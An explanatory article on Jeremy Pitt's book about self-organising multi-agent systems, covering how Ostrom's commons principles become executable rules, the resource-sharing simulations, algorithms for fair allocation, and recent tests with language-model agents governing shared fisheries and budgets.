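# Jeremy Pitt's book Self-Organising Multi-Agent Systems: Algorithmic Foundations of Cyber-Anarcho-Socialism

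## What the book argues and the research it brings together

*Self-Organising Multi-Agent Systems: Algorithmic Foundations of Cyber-Anarcho-Socialism* is a computer science book by Jeremy Pitt, Professor of Intelligent and Self-Organising Systems at Imperial College London. It is about how independent computer programs, with or without people, can share scarce resources under rules they make themselves and can change as they go. Pitt draws largely on the social sciences, particularly political economist Elinor Ostrom's work on how communities look after shared land and water, and turns these ideas into algorithms. "Cyber-anarcho-socialism" is a political name for the resulting design philosophy.

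World Scientific published the book as a 400-page hardback on 7 October 2021. It is for advanced undergraduates, master's and PhD students in computer science and artificial intelligence, and has enough material for an entire course. It is rather personal for a textbook. According to Venner (2025), in *Abstract for Multi-Agent Simulation for Cyber-Physical-Social System Design*, the first chapter has humorous asides in its footnotes and goes over Pitt's history in the field.

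The ten chapters fall into three parts. *Foundations* introduces multi-agent systems and self-organising systems. *Strategic Interaction* covers game theory, which studies choices whose payoff depends on what others choose; social choice theory, which studies ways of combining many preferences into one decision, such as voting; alternative dispute resolution, which means settling disputes outside court; and Ostrom's theory of institutions, which deals with communities that write rules. *Social Interaction* takes up fairness, shared knowledge and government, with chapters on computational justice, artificial social construction, knowledge aggregation and algorithmic self-governance.

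### Agents and made-up rules

In this field, an agent is a piece of software that makes its own choices. In *Self-Governing Multi-Agent Systems*, lecture slides written after the book, Pitt and Mertzani (2024) describe an agent in engineering terms as a process that has its own internal state, communicates by passing messages, and has been delegated a task by its owner. A multi-agent system consists of several agents that interact without one controller deciding for all of them. In mixed systems, some of the agents are people.

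Venner notes that the book's running example is a smart home in a community energy system. Such a system might include a few dozen neighbouring houses, with solar panels on some roofs and one or two small wind turbines. If each house uses only what it generates, one may waste power at noon while another runs short in the evening. *The Algorithmic Governance of Common-Pool Resources*, an earlier essay for general readers by Pitt and Diaconescu, describes an alternative in which the houses put their energy into a common pool and an algorithm computes each one's share. Pooling evens out the surpluses and shortages. When demand is about to exceed supply, the houses can also cut back together to prevent a blackout.

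If software agents run the batteries and the sharing by themselves, the system is cyber-physical, and Pitt and Mertzani describe the humans as out of the loop. The system is socio-technical if the residents supervise their agents (on the loop) or take part in the decisions alongside them (in the loop).

Everything else in the book depends on what Pitt calls conventional rules, which people make up and can later amend or break. One example is a rule among residents who share a battery that homes with medical equipment draw power first. The battery's capacity, by contrast, is a physical fact that the residents can't change by voting.

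Someone with the right standing can change a conventional rule by declaring it changed. When the chair of the residents' meeting declares a motion carried, the rule changes, but the same words shouted from the back of the room have no effect. The chair's standing is called institutionalised power. A system of agents needs an explicit record of who holds this power, because otherwise no agent could tell whether a declared rule change was valid.

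Self-organisation here means that the members of a system choose and change their own rules while it runs. A set of such rules is an institution, and an electronic institution is one in a form that computers can apply. The term self-organisation also brings to mind biological examples such as flocking. In Boids, a well-known flocking simulation, each simulated bird keeps its distance from its neighbours, steers towards their average position and matches their heading, and a flock appears without a leader. But the birds are all alike and cannot change the behaviour the programmer gave them. Pitt and Mertzani want agents that differ from one another, learn, and agree on rules that they can later amend.

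### Why a common pool is hard to keep

In their 2012 article *Axiomatisation of Socio-Economic Principles for Self-Organising Institutions*, Pitt, Schaumeier and Artikis list what makes sharing resources difficult in an open network. Decisions come too fast and too often for a human operator. Nobody is in charge, and the agents have no common goal or common knowledge on which to base decisions. Some of them will break the rules, by mistake or on purpose. In each round, the agents contribute to a shared pool, request a share, receive an allocation and then take resources, and they may take more than they were allocated.

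For the contributing stage they use the linear public good game, a standard tool in experiments on free riding. Each of n players starts with a quantity of resource and contributes an amount rᵢ between 0 and 1. Player i's payoff is

uᵢ = (α/n) Σⱼ rⱼ + β(1 − rᵢ), where α > β and α/n < β.

The first term is the player's equal share of the group's total contributions after they are multiplied by α. The second is the value of what the player kept, at β per unit. The condition α > β means that a unit is worth more in the pool than in a private store, but α/n < β means that the player who contributes it gets back less than it would have been worth if kept.

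Suppose there are five houses with one unit each, α = 2 and β = 1. A unit in the pool becomes two, and each house receives 0.4 units.

| Houses that contribute | Payoff to each contributor | Payoff to each free rider | Total for all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.0 | – | 10 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 2.6 | 9 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 2.2 | 8 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 7 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 1.4 | 6 |
| 0 | – | 1.0 | 5 |

If all five houses contribute, each gets 2, and if none does, each gets 1. If only one withholds, it gets 2.6 and the other four get 1.6. A house that stops contributing always gains 0.6 and lowers the group's total by 1. Withholding is therefore the dominant strategy, meaning it gives a house the highest return whatever the others do, but if all five withhold, each gets half of what it would have got had they all contributed.

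The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that self-interested people in a large group will not act for their common good unless they are coerced or privately rewarded. Three years later the biologist Garrett Hardin described the "tragedy of the commons", in which users ruin a shared resource even though none of them wants to. Many people concluded that only a central authority or private ownership can save such a resource. Pitt and colleagues reply that an engineer of open, distributed systems can use neither remedy, because a privatised system is no longer open and a centralised one is no longer distributed. That is true almost by definition, and it applies only to designers who need those properties.

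Ostrom's fieldwork suggested another solution. Communities she studied in Spain, Switzerland, Japan and the United States had managed their own forests, pastures or irrigation channels, sometimes over generations, by making rules about who could use them and how. She shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics for this work. Her finding doesn't contradict the arithmetic of the game. The players in the table can only choose how much to contribute, whereas Ostrom's villagers could also talk, watch each other and agree on penalties. With the numbers above, a fine of more than 0.6 for each withheld unit would make contributing the better choice, provided that somebody notices the withholding and the group has the resources to keep watch.

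Rules alone do not guarantee success, and Ostrom drew up eight design principles to distinguish the institutions that lasted from those that collapsed. Pitt and colleagues also care most about whether a sharing scheme lasts. They rank this above the optimality of any single allocation, because a farmer who empties the reservoir does very well this season but gets nothing afterwards.

### From social theory to running program

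Pitt argues that social scientists have recorded how real groups solved problems that open computer systems now face. The solutions consist of rules that specify who may act, in which role, under what conditions and to what effect. A logician can write these rules in a logic that a computer executes directly, so the written rules are also the program. A designer who wants a durable or fair system can then give the agents the rule-making procedures that produced durability or fairness among people, and let the agents decide the actual rules.

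The publisher's description of the book calls the hoped-for result "planned emergence". The phrase was in use well before 2021. It appears in the title of Keogh and Sonenberg's 2014 paper, *Designing for Planned Emergence in Multi-agent Systems*, and Pitt had used it too. In *Engineering Self-Organising Electronic Institutions*, a commentator for the P2P Foundation took it from an earlier paper by Pitt and others, which tried to combine control from the top with adaptation from below. The commentator welcomed the attempt but did not think the paper had worked out how to engineer a digital commons. Pitt and Diaconescu place the planning at a middle level. Individuals organise themselves at the bottom, and the result for the whole group may be bad, so Pitt and Diaconescu put a framework of rules in between to steer the result towards what most of the community wants. In the energy village,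 the designer would decide how residents propose and adopt a rule for sharing power, but not how much power each house gets.

Pitt's method for getting from the theory to the program is sociologically inspired computing. (In a later position paper, *For Flux Sake*, Pitt and Hart prefer "socially-inspired" because the ideas may also come from philosophy, psychology or economics.) Jones, Artikis and Pitt presented the method in 2012 in *The Design of Intelligent Socio-Technical Systems*, partly out of irritation with their own discipline. They complained that computer scientists tend to jump from a loose description of a social concept to whatever formula is convenient to compute. One of their examples is a published model of normative power, the power to create or change obligations. In that model, a label such as "professor" marks an agent as able to oblige a student to write a conference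 paper, but the formula doesn't explain what being able to exercise the power consists in, so nobody can tell what the simplification has left out.

Their remedy is to go more slowly. The first step is theory construction, in which researchers observe a social phenomenon and describe it in ordinary language. The second is formal characterisation. The analyst first works out the structure of the concept in a logic rich enough to express it, without considering whether a computer could handle it, and then writes a simpler version that a machine can handle, knowing what the simplification leaves out. The third step, "principled operationalisation", is to build a working model from that version and record what the builder selected and why. Finally, the researchers run the system and observe its performance. In practice, they move back and forth between these steps.

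Pitt and Hart give an example of a rule from the formal stage. An agent has the power to declare the result of a vote if it occupies the role of chair, the voting has closed, a quorum has voted, and the result follows from the votes under the institution's counting method. The rule is written in the Event Calculus, a logic for working out what holds at a given time from the events that have happened. Members can change the quorum and the counting method while the system runs. With two possible quorums and three counting methods, this one rule has six versions, and each additional rule multiplies that number.

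Jones and colleagues trace part of the method to research on artificial life, where scientists build an artificial system to test a theory about the natural one. Pitt has a different purpose, which affects how much his experiments can prove. Pitt and Diaconescu state that the formal versions of Ostrom's ideas are not models of how human societies work. A successful simulation is evidence that certain rules, written in a certain way, work for certain simulated agents. It does not confirm Ostrom's account of irrigation in Spain, and it is little evidence of what residents would do once they share an energy system with their software, although such systems are among the book's intended applications.

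The word "planned" should also be read modestly, because according to Pitt and Hart no single set of rules seems to be best for every population and environment, and no known algorithm computes the ideal set for a particular case. They add that people respond to the incentives a rule creates rather than simply complying with it, so a new rule changes the behaviour it was written for. They also acknowledge that work on self-governing electronic institutions had mostly used populations of fixed size and ability in environments that hardly changed. These limits, acknowledged by one of the programme's founders, affect the last step of the argument, from good mechanisms to good outcomes, far more than the earlier steps.

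### The earlier work behind the chapters

The research programme began about two decades before the book, with ALFEBIITE, a European Union-funded project that started in 2000 and brought computer scientists together with philosophers, cognitive scientists and lawyers. The project produced the idea of an open agent society, which drew on Karl Popper's open society. Such a society has no central control, no agent has a monopoly on truth, and the laws apply to everybody. Alexander Artikis and Marek Sergot worked out how to specify the powers, permissions and obligations of its members. Artikis then added procedures that let the agents change the specification at run time, for instance by pausing an activity to vote on its rules.

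The 2012 article by Pitt, Schaumeier and Artikis combined that machinery with Ostrom's principles, the subject of the book's sixth chapter. In a second strand of research, which corresponds to the chapter on computational justice, Pitt worked with Dídac Busquets and Sam Macbeth to examine whether the resulting allocations were fair, drawing on the philosopher Nicholas Rescher's theory of distributive justice. A third strand, with the political scientist and historian Josiah Ober, concerned democratic self-government, the subject of the final chapter. *Social Deliberation vs. Social Contracts in Self-Governing Voluntary Organisations* (2024) cites the book and the papers from all three strands.

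Most of the technical content is therefore synthesis. The method, the logic of changeable rules, the Ostrom experiments, the work on justice and the phrase "planned emergence" were all in print by 2021. The book connects them in a single argument, in an order that a student can follow, and adds the background that journal articles leave out. Its subject keywords include the prisoner's dilemma, Arrow's impossibility theorem, the Condorcet jury theorem, forgiveness, and Qu-Prolog, a logic programming language that can be used to write a simple agent. The political label in the subtitle also gives the collection a stated purpose.

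The book has since grown into a course of ten lectures, which Pitt and Mertzani first gave at a European summer school on artificial intelligence in Athens in July 2024. The course adds newer material on social influence and on agents that learn. Imperial College London lists the "iron law of oligarchy" among the problems it covers. This is the tendency of organisations to end up controlled by a few members, and self-governing systems modelled on human societies could inherit it.

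## How Ostrom's principles become rules a computer can run

The main research behind the sixth chapter of *Self-Organising Multi-Agent Systems* is the 2012 article by Pitt and colleagues, who turned six of Ostrom's eight design principles into logical rules and simulated groups of agents that followed or broke them. The eight principles are:

1. Clear boundaries: everyone knows who may draw on the resource and what the resource includes.
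2. Local fit: the rules about taking and contributing suit the place and its present condition.
3. Collective choice: the people who live under the everyday rules help to choose and change them.
4. Monitoring: the users, or monitors who answer to them, watch the resource and each other.
5. Graduated sanctions: penalties start small and grow with further offences.
6. Conflict resolution: members can settle disputes quickly and cheaply.
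7. Freedom to organise: outside authorities do not overrule the group's right to make its own rules.
8. Nesting: in a large system, small institutions sit inside bigger ones.

Ostrom also sorted rules into three levels. Operational-choice rules govern daily business, such as how much a household may take and what happens if it takes more. In an energy village, one might be "each home may draw five kilowatt-hours this evening". Collective-choice rules govern how the group picks its operational rules, fills its offices and settles disputes. An example is "a simple majority sets the evening ration". Constitutional-choice rules set out who may write the collective-choice rules, and how, such as "only households that own a share of the battery may change the voting system".

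Rules are harder to change at each higher level. While members argue about the ration, the rules for the argument don't change, so everybody knows what to expect. Artikis's procedures for changing rules at run time had similar layers, because agents could start a further procedure to change the rules of the first. Pitt and colleagues matched Ostrom's levels to these layers, although they wrote no constitutional-choice rules for their own system.

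### Offices, powers and duties

The Event Calculus represents an institution as a set of facts whose values change over time, such as whether agent A is a member or which method is currently used to share out the resource. An event gives a fact a new value, which it keeps until a later event changes it. A program can therefore use a dated list of events to work out who held which office and which rules applied at any moment.

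An ordinary member can vote, request resources and appeal against a sanction. There are also three offices. The gatekeeper admits and excludes members. The monitor checks the resource level and what members take. The monitor must also be a member, which satisfies Ostrom's requirement about who monitors. The head calls votes, declares results, allocates resources, imposes sanctions and appoints the gatekeeper and monitor.

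For each act, the rules distinguish physical ability, institutionalised power and permission. Any agent connected to the pool can physically draw from it. Only a member who is not under sanction has the power to make a demand, and the same message from anyone else does not count as one. An agent can also have a power without permission to use it. Under one version of the rules, the gatekeeper has the power to exclude any member, but has permission only when that member's sanctions have reached a set level. An earlier exclusion would be valid but would break the rules.

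Some acts are obligatory. After a ballot closes, the head must declare the result that follows from the votes and the counting method. The head must also grant valid demands according to the sharing method in force, so members are entitled to their allocations.

Seven settings can change while the system runs. Five are methods for admitting members, excluding them, sharing the resource, counting votes and resolving disputes. The other two are how often the monitor reports and how many sanctions lead to exclusion. For example, the gatekeeper may have to admit every applicant who meets fixed conditions, or it may use its discretion. Either one officer or a jury of members may decide whether to exclude someone.

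### One offence, from the vote to the appeal

Pitt and colleagues give two short sequences of events that fit together into a single case with three members: a, b (the monitor) and c (the head). The members begin with a queue, in which the head serves demands in order of arrival. The quantities below are illustrative.

| Event | Effect under the rules |
|---|---|
| c opens a ballot on the sharing method | Each member has the power to vote once |
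| a and b vote for rationing | The votes go on one list and the voters' names on another, in sorted order, so the ballot stays private |
| c closes the ballot | c must declare the winner |
| c declares rationing | Rationing replaces the queue |
| a demands 50 units when the ration is 40 | The demand joins the list |
| c allocates 40 units to a | a is entitled to 40, the smaller of its demand and the ration |
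| a takes 50 units | The institution's records do not change yet |
| b reports a | a's offence count rises from 0 to 1 |
| c sanctions a | a's sanction level rises to 1, and a loses the power to make demands |
| a appeals | c has the power to uphold or reject the appeal |
| c upholds the appeal | a's sanction level and offence count both return to 0 |

Agent a broke a rule that it had voted for. If c had rejected the appeal, a would have stayed under sanction until c reset a's level, and the offence would have remained on a's record. A second offence would have raised a to level 2, and the gatekeeper could then have excluded it if the institution had set its limit at that level. A successful appeal clears the record, so the institution can treat an honest mistake differently from theft.

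The same agent, c, appoints the monitor, imposes the sanction and hears the appeal against it. Most human groups would want someone else to hear the appeal. Pitt and colleagues describe the procedure as simple and assume that the monitor always reports correctly. The dispute-resolution setting allows other methods, such as mediation, but the article works out only the appeal to c.

### The simulation

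Each run had 120 agents, 100 of them members and 20 outsiders. The pool held up to 10,000 units. Its refill rate changed every 50 steps between low, moderate and high, so the members could not always take what they wanted. Under the queue, each member asked for about 50 units in nine steps out of ten, or roughly 4,500 units a step for the whole group. In low periods, the refill was at most 3,500.

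A run ended when the pool was empty, when no members were left, or after 500 steps. Pitt and colleagues ran each setting 100 times and measured welfare as the total the agents took from the pool, regardless of who took it. The theoretical maximum was about 2,002,000 units.

In the first experiment every member obeyed the rules, but half the outsiders stole from the pool. In the second, half the members could also take up to 20 per cent more than their allocation, and 5 per cent of members took the wrong amount by mistake.

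| Members | Principles in force | Total welfare | Fate of the pools |
|---|---|---|---|
| All comply | Boundaries | 597,000 | All empty after about 140 steps |
| All comply | Boundaries and local fit | 780,000 | A fifth lasted more than twice as long |
| All comply | The above and collective choice | 1,993,000 | All survived |
| Half comply | Boundaries, local fit and collective choice | 764,500 | Four-fifths empty before step 140, the rest soon after step 300 |
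| Half comply | The above and monitoring | 1,000,000 | Very few ran dry |
| Half comply | The above and graduated sanctions | 1,537,000 | None ran dry |
| Half comply | The above and appeals | 1,581,000 | Very few ran dry |

Monitoring alone saved most of the pools, but a single reported offence meant exclusion, and well over half the members lost their places, many of them because of a mistake. With graduated sanctions, an offender could make no demands for five steps after its first offence, ten after its second and fifteen after its third, and was excluded only if it offended again. It could also decide to behave better after a ban ended, and many more members stayed.

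Even more members stayed in when they could appeal. The head withdrew a sanction if nobody had reported the member during the previous 30 steps. Some deliberate offenders escaped punishment this way and had less reason to reform, which is why a few pools were depleted.

The most impressive result is the jump from 780,000 to 1,993,000 when members start to choose the sharing method. Each member voted for the queue if the pool looked plentiful, typically more than three-quarters full, and for rationing otherwise. Without collective choice, an outside party decided by the same process, but only once every 50 steps, whereas the members voted at every step. The two cases therefore differ in how often decisions were made as well as in who made them. Pitt and colleagues attribute the difference in results to the outsider's slow reactions. An outside controller that checked the pool at every step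 might have done just as well, so the experiment is better evidence for quick adaptation than for participation.

These agents drew on a resource that came from outside. In 2011, Pitt, Schaumeier and Artikis had also tried the harder case where agents supply the resource themselves, using the public goods game. They report that even groups initially biased towards free riding did nearly as well as an ideal central controller with perfectly obedient agents.

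### Are the principles "necessary and sufficient"?

Pitt and colleagues go further than their results support when they conclude that Ostrom's principles are "necessary and sufficient" for electronic institutions that last and sustain their resource.

The researchers added the principles one after another. The obvious way to test whether each principle is necessary would have been to start with all of them, remove one at a time and see whether the institution fails. If boundaries are always in force, the other five principles can be on or off in 32 combinations, and the experiments cover six of these. They don't show, for example, whether graduated sanctions would have worked without collective choice.

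Some of the results are also evidence against the claim that all the principles are necessary. Obedient members did very well without monitoring, sanctions or appeals, so at most those principles are necessary for groups that contain rule-breakers. Even in those groups, the pools did not need appeals to survive. No pool ran dry with the first five principles in force, and a few did once the researchers added the sixth, which covers appeals. Appeals did help membership and raised welfare by about 3 per cent.

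Sufficiency runs into the cost of monitoring. Every check on a member used up 50 units from the pool. At the high setting the monitor checked 10 per cent of members at each step, which cost about 500 units when there were 100 members. That is as much as 50 cheats could gain if each exceeded an allocation of 50 by the full 20 per cent. In further runs without accidental errors, the researchers varied the frequency:

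| Monitoring of members | Welfare if all members comply | Welfare if half comply |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,987,000 | 606,000 |
| 1 per cent at each step | 1,829,000 | 734,000 |
| 10 per cent at each step | 405,000 | 1,306,000 |

Frequent monitoring of honest members emptied every pool before step 150. With dishonest members, frequent monitoring more than doubled welfare, though 30 per cent of the pools were still emptied.

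A defender could reply that too much monitoring violates the principle of local fit, which Pitt and Diaconescu take to cover the members' character as well as the surroundings. But the claim would then mean little more than that institutions last when their rules suit their circumstances. Pitt and colleagues accept that the settings have to match the environment and that an institution would need some way to learn what its members are like. They also cite later research that extends Ostrom's analysis to more than 30 factors.

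The welfare figures are less closely connected to the logic than later accounts suggest. Rules of this kind can run as a logic program, but the figures come from the 2012 simulator, where the Event Calculus rules served as a specification for functions written in C++. The article lists this among its limitations. Pitt and Diaconescu describe the same work as a conversion into Prolog, a logic programming language, and Pitt and Mertzani describe the protocols in their 2024 slides as "directly executed".

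That version also simplified the institution. The only rule agents could break was the limit on how much they took. A head could not rig a count and a monitor could not lie, so the simulation did not test the institution against corrupt officers. The researchers also programmed the agents' behaviour, including their willingness to vote for rationing in hard times and to behave better after a sanction.

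### Tests with language-model agents

With language models, researchers can test such rules on agents whose votes are not scripted. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) gave groups of five agents a shared fishery and let them write laws as short Python programs, which took effect if a majority approved. This tests collective choice, but not Ostrom's principles as a set. When there were enough fish for everybody, lawmaking raised the share of groups that completed twelve rounds without anyone starving from 52.5 to 75 per cent, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. When fish were scarce, making laws hardly helped. Agents often proposed removing members to reduce demand, but they passed only 1.6 per cent of the proposals whose preview named who would go. The scripted voters of 2012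 never rejected a painful rule in this way. *Restitution Over Deterrence* tested sanctions in a similar fishery, which one greedy agent wiped out within two or three rounds. Outcomes were 2.7 to 4.3 times better when a majority vote could return that agent's catch to the pool. *AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) is the most complete design, with a mechanism for each of the eight principles and a planned trial of up to 1,000 agents, but it reports no results.

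Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, studied agents that each served a different user and had to share a computing budget, a clinic's calendar, a group order or a queue for software changes. In all four settings, the teams did worse than a single agent serving everybody. With the computing budget, teams of Claude Opus 5 agents that could message each other achieved 30 per cent of the best possible value, compared with 64 per cent for the single agent. Adding a lead agent improved the teams' results. These results suggest that capable agents that can communicate will not necessarily organise themselves well. The study did not test Ostrom's principles, because the agents did not vote on rules or choose anyone to enforce them.

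### From one institution to many

The two principles missing from the simulation concern an institution's relations with others. Freedom to organise held automatically because the program had no outside authority. Pitt and colleagues left nesting for later, but they attached an institution's name to every rule so that several institutions could eventually operate side by side. Pitt and Mertzani explain that nesting describes the structure of a large system, while freedom to organise limits what the higher levels may impose on the lower ones.

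They illustrate the problem of scale with rice farming in Bali, drawing on a 1993 study by Lansing and Kremer. The farmers belong to local irrigation groups called subaks, and many subaks share the water of one catchment. If they all plant at the same time, there isn't enough water for everyone. Planting at different times spreads out the demand for water, but pests then always have a crop to move on to, whereas a shared fallow period would starve them. Water temples coordinate planting among groups of subaks, at a scale between the single subak and the whole catchment, and this produces the largest harvest.

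Energy communities could face a similar problem. Each might manage its own pool sensibly and still help overload a cable it shares with its neighbours. Somebody would have to coordinate them, which would mean interfering with rules each community had made for itself. Pitt and Diaconescu propose nested communities that pursue their own aims, follow some instructions from the larger body and deal with each problem at the lowest possible level. They regard having communities pursue their own aims while following instructions as one of the main difficulties in building such a system, and they offer no procedure for deciding when the larger body should prevail.

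## Algorithms for fair shares and democratic self-rule

An energy village could score well on the 2012 simulation's welfare measure even if three houses got nearly all the power. In his research on fairness, Pitt addresses this problem using the theory Rescher set out in *Distributive Justice* (1966).

### Seven grounds for a share

Rescher identified seven main views, held at various times, about how a society should treat people when it shares things out:

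1. as equals
2. according to their needs
3. according to their productive contribution
4. according to their efforts and sacrifices
5. according to the value of their services to society
6. according to supply and demand
7. according to their ability, merit or achievements

Rescher called these views canons and argued that none was enough by itself. If electricity were shared out by contribution alone, a family with a shaded roof might get none. If only need counted, people would have less reason to buy solar panels. He proposed treating people according to their legitimate claims, meaning the grounds that are relevant in each case. Somebody then has to decide which claims are legitimate, how to combine them and what to do when they conflict.

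Pitt and Mertzani (2024), in *Distributive Justice*, add that many standard tests of fairness don't suit shortages. Suppose three homes each need 5 kilowatt-hours to run a washing machine and there are only 10 to share. Equal shares treat the homes alike, but none of them can run its machine. The usual tests also tend to assess one allocation at a time, whereas neighbours with a common battery share it every evening.

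### From claims to a queue

In *The pursuit of computational justice in open systems* (2013), Pitt, Busquets and Riveret represent each claim as a function that ranks the members by their records. The functions use only behaviour that the institution can observe, because nobody can inspect an agent's private needs.

| Ground | Who ranks first |
|---|---|
| Equality (three functions) | The agent with the lowest average allocation, the fewest rounds with an allocation, or the lowest satisfaction |
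| Need | The agent with the lowest average demand |
| Contribution | The agent with the highest average contribution |
| Effort | The agent with the most rounds as a member |
| Service to society | The agent with the most rounds as head |
| Supply and demand | The agent that has most often taken exactly its allocation |

No function represents merit, because merit is not relevant in this setting. The need function is a rough translation of Rescher's idea. It discourages agents from exaggerating, but also moves a house that really needs a lot of power towards the back.

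Each function then votes in a Borda count, a method that turns rankings into points. With n agents, the agent in place k gets n − k + 1 points. Every function i has a weight wᵢ, and the final score of agent a is

B(a) = Σᵢ wᵢ Bᵢ(a),

where Bᵢ(a) is the number of points that function i gives to a. The agent with the highest score goes to the front of a queue. The head grants each request in full, from the front, until the resource runs out.

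Pitt and Mertzani work through a case with three agents and three claims, each with a weight of 1/3:

| Agent | Points from claim 1 | Points from claim 2 | Points from claim 3 | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5/3 |
| a₂ | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| a₃ | 2 | 2 | 3 | 7/3 |

Agent a₃ goes first, although two of the three claims rank another agent above it. If each agent asks for 5 units and the pool holds 10, a₃ and a₂ get 5 each and a₁ gets nothing.

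After each round, the members vote on the weights, in line with Ostrom's third principle. Each agent ranks the claims by how many points it got from them, and tied claims split their points:

| Voter | Claim 1 | Claim 2 | Claim 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| a₂ | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| a₃ | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Total | 5.5 | 6 | 6.5 |

The average total is 6, so the weight of claim 1 falls, the weight of claim 2 stays the same, and the weight of claim 3, which put a₃ first, rises. Agents vote for the claims that have favoured them, and this alone could keep the same agent first permanently. The equality functions counteract this, because an agent that has just received power has a higher average allocation and so ranks lower under them.

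### The fairness experiments

Pitt, Busquets and Macbeth tested the algorithm with simulated agents, first in a 2012 paper with Schaumeier. They used a harder version of the public goods game, in which every agent needs more than it can generate and so depends on the others. An agent can cheat by holding back resources, asking for more than it needs or taking more than its allocation.

Each agent also has a satisfaction level σ between 0 and 1. If its allocation covers its demand, σ rises to σ + α(1 − σ), and otherwise it falls to σ − βσ, where α and β set the speed of change. An agent whose satisfaction stays below a threshold for a set number of rounds leaves permanently. A group can therefore collapse because dissatisfied members leave, even if the resource remains.

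The researchers mixed compliant agents with cheats and compared four ways of sharing: claims with voted weights, claims with fixed weights, rationing and random allocation. Only voted weights produced a group that lasted and benefited its compliant members. No smaller set of claims they tried achieved this, which fits Rescher's view that no single canon is enough. When agents could choose between groups that used different methods, the compliant ones preferred voted weights.

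To measure fairness, the researchers divided what each member had received over the whole run by what it had demanded. They then calculated the Gini index of these fractions, a measure of inequality that is 0 when all are equal. Voted weights gave a more equal result than rationing or fixed weights, even though individual rounds were often very unequal. The three homes show how this can happen if each asks for 5 kilowatt-hours every evening and the pool holds 10:

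| Evening | Home 1 | Home 2 | Home 3 | Gini index, this evening | Gini index, totals so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0.33 | 0 |

The power is shared equally unfairly every evening, but after three evenings each home has had 10 kilowatt-hours and done two loads of washing. This helps someone with medical equipment less, because they can't wait until the next day for power.

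The comparison with fixed weights is the most informative, because the claims and the queue are the same in both cases. But, like the 2012 test of collective choice, it doesn't separate the effect of voting from that of frequent adjustment. The comparison with rationing is less even-handed, because an agent that gets 90 per cent of its demand loses as much satisfaction as one that gets nothing. This penalises any method that gives many members slightly less than they asked for. The reported fairness ranking leaves out random allocation, although drawing lots every evening should also even out in the end.

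The members control the weights but not the list of claims, which the designers wrote. Two of the functions favour established members over newcomers, because effort rewards long membership and service rewards time as head. Pitt and Mertzani accept that the method is objectively fair only if everyone agrees on the claims and how the weights adapt.

The voting method can also change the outcome. Pitt and Mertzani (2024), in *Consensus*, adapt a story from Pliny in which the Roman Senate must decide whether to acquit, banish or execute a dead consul's slaves. The largest faction, with 37 per cent, wants death, so death wins a simple three-way vote. Banishment wins if the senators compare the options in pairs. The smallest faction, with 28 per cent, can get an acquittal if it arranges for the Senate to choose between banishment and death first. It votes for death, which wins that round and then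 loses to acquittal by 63 to 37. Members of an energy village could manipulate a Borda count in similar ways.

### Do members feel fairly treated?

Members can feel unfairly treated even when their total shares are fair. Interactional justice concerns how an institution treats people and whether it explains its decisions to them. In *Interactional Justice for Sustainable Management of Common-Pool Resources*, Pitt and Diaconescu (2017) propose that each agent assess its own treatment, that the agents combine these assessments into a collective one, and that they change the rules if the collective assessment is poor.

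Pitt and Mertzani (2024), in *Knowledge Management*, give an algorithm for the first two steps. An agent scores its utility, its satisfaction and how closely the actual allocation matches the order that its own preferred claims would have produced. It exchanges scores with its neighbours in a social network and calculates a "mindset" μ, which depends on its own scores and on how equal the scores are among its neighbours. The agents then repeatedly exchange opinions. Each new opinion is a weighted average of the opinions an agent hears, and the weights depend on affinity:

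affinity of i with j = 1 − |oⱼ − μᵢ| / max(μᵢ, 1 − μᵢ),

where oⱼ is the opinion that j expresses. Agent i multiplies its confidence in j by one plus this affinity and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose an agent with a mindset of 0.4 has equal confidence in two neighbours, who express opinions of 0.4 and 0.7. The affinities are 1 and 0.5, so the weights move from 0.5 each to about 0.57 and 0.43. Agents listen more to those who already think as they do.

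In the experiments, 30 agents went through 100 rounds of allocation and 50 rounds of opinion exchange. None of the six simple methods, which included rationing, taking turns and random allocation, produced a distribution that the agents individually thought fair. After exchanging opinions, they could collectively find the outcome satisfactory if it seemed the same for everyone.

When a corrupt allocator favoured a clique, the agents could not distinguish this from an ordinary allocation method, and discussion still drew them towards the view that things were the same for everyone. A clique whose members were all connected to each other could apparently take too much without consequences, though the outsiders could resist if they were all connected too. The algorithm therefore measures contentment, and people can be content because they don't know that someone is cheating them.

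In 2017, how to improve the rules after a bad assessment was a question for further research. In 2024, Pitt and Mertzani still presented it as a hypothesis that a system could recognise and reform its unjust institutions.

Pitt, Busquets and Riveret call the whole programme computational justice, and it also covers punishment and procedure. Retributive justice concerns sanctions, appeals and whether a penalty fits the offence. When agents chose how often to monitor, frequent cheating led them to monitor more until there was nothing left to share, unless the researchers imposed a cap. Procedural justice concerns whether the procedures are fit for purpose and worth the resources they use. In 2013, Pitt and colleagues wrote that they had barely begun to formalise the procedural and interactional parts.

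### What Athens knew

The clique experiment suggests that fair sharing depends on what members can find out and whether they can act on it together. Josiah Ober makes a similar argument about classical Athens in *Democracy and Knowledge* (2008). As Pitt and Diaconescu summarise it, Athens outperformed rival city-states of similar size and resources, and its democracy lasted nearly 200 years, largely because it organised useful knowledge well.

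Knowledge aggregation brought together what individual citizens knew. The city rewarded people for sharing information, sometimes only with public esteem, made communication easy, and sorted what was true and relevant from what was not. Knowledge alignment then helped citizens act together. They might follow the first person to move, a well-informed leader, a rule they expected others to obey, or a credible commitment. For example, a man who turned up with armour and a weapon showed that he was committed to fighting. Knowledge codification turned what had worked into written laws, which were stable enough for people to make plans. The Athenians amended these laws through the same process of deciding and coordinating.

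Voting is one way to aggregate knowledge. According to Condorcet's jury theorem, if jurors judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, a majority is more reliable than a single juror. If each has a 60 per cent chance of being right, the majority on a jury of three is right 65 per cent of the time, and the majority on a jury of 101 about 98 per cent. But citizens who talk to each other are not independent, and a rumour can mislead all of them at once.

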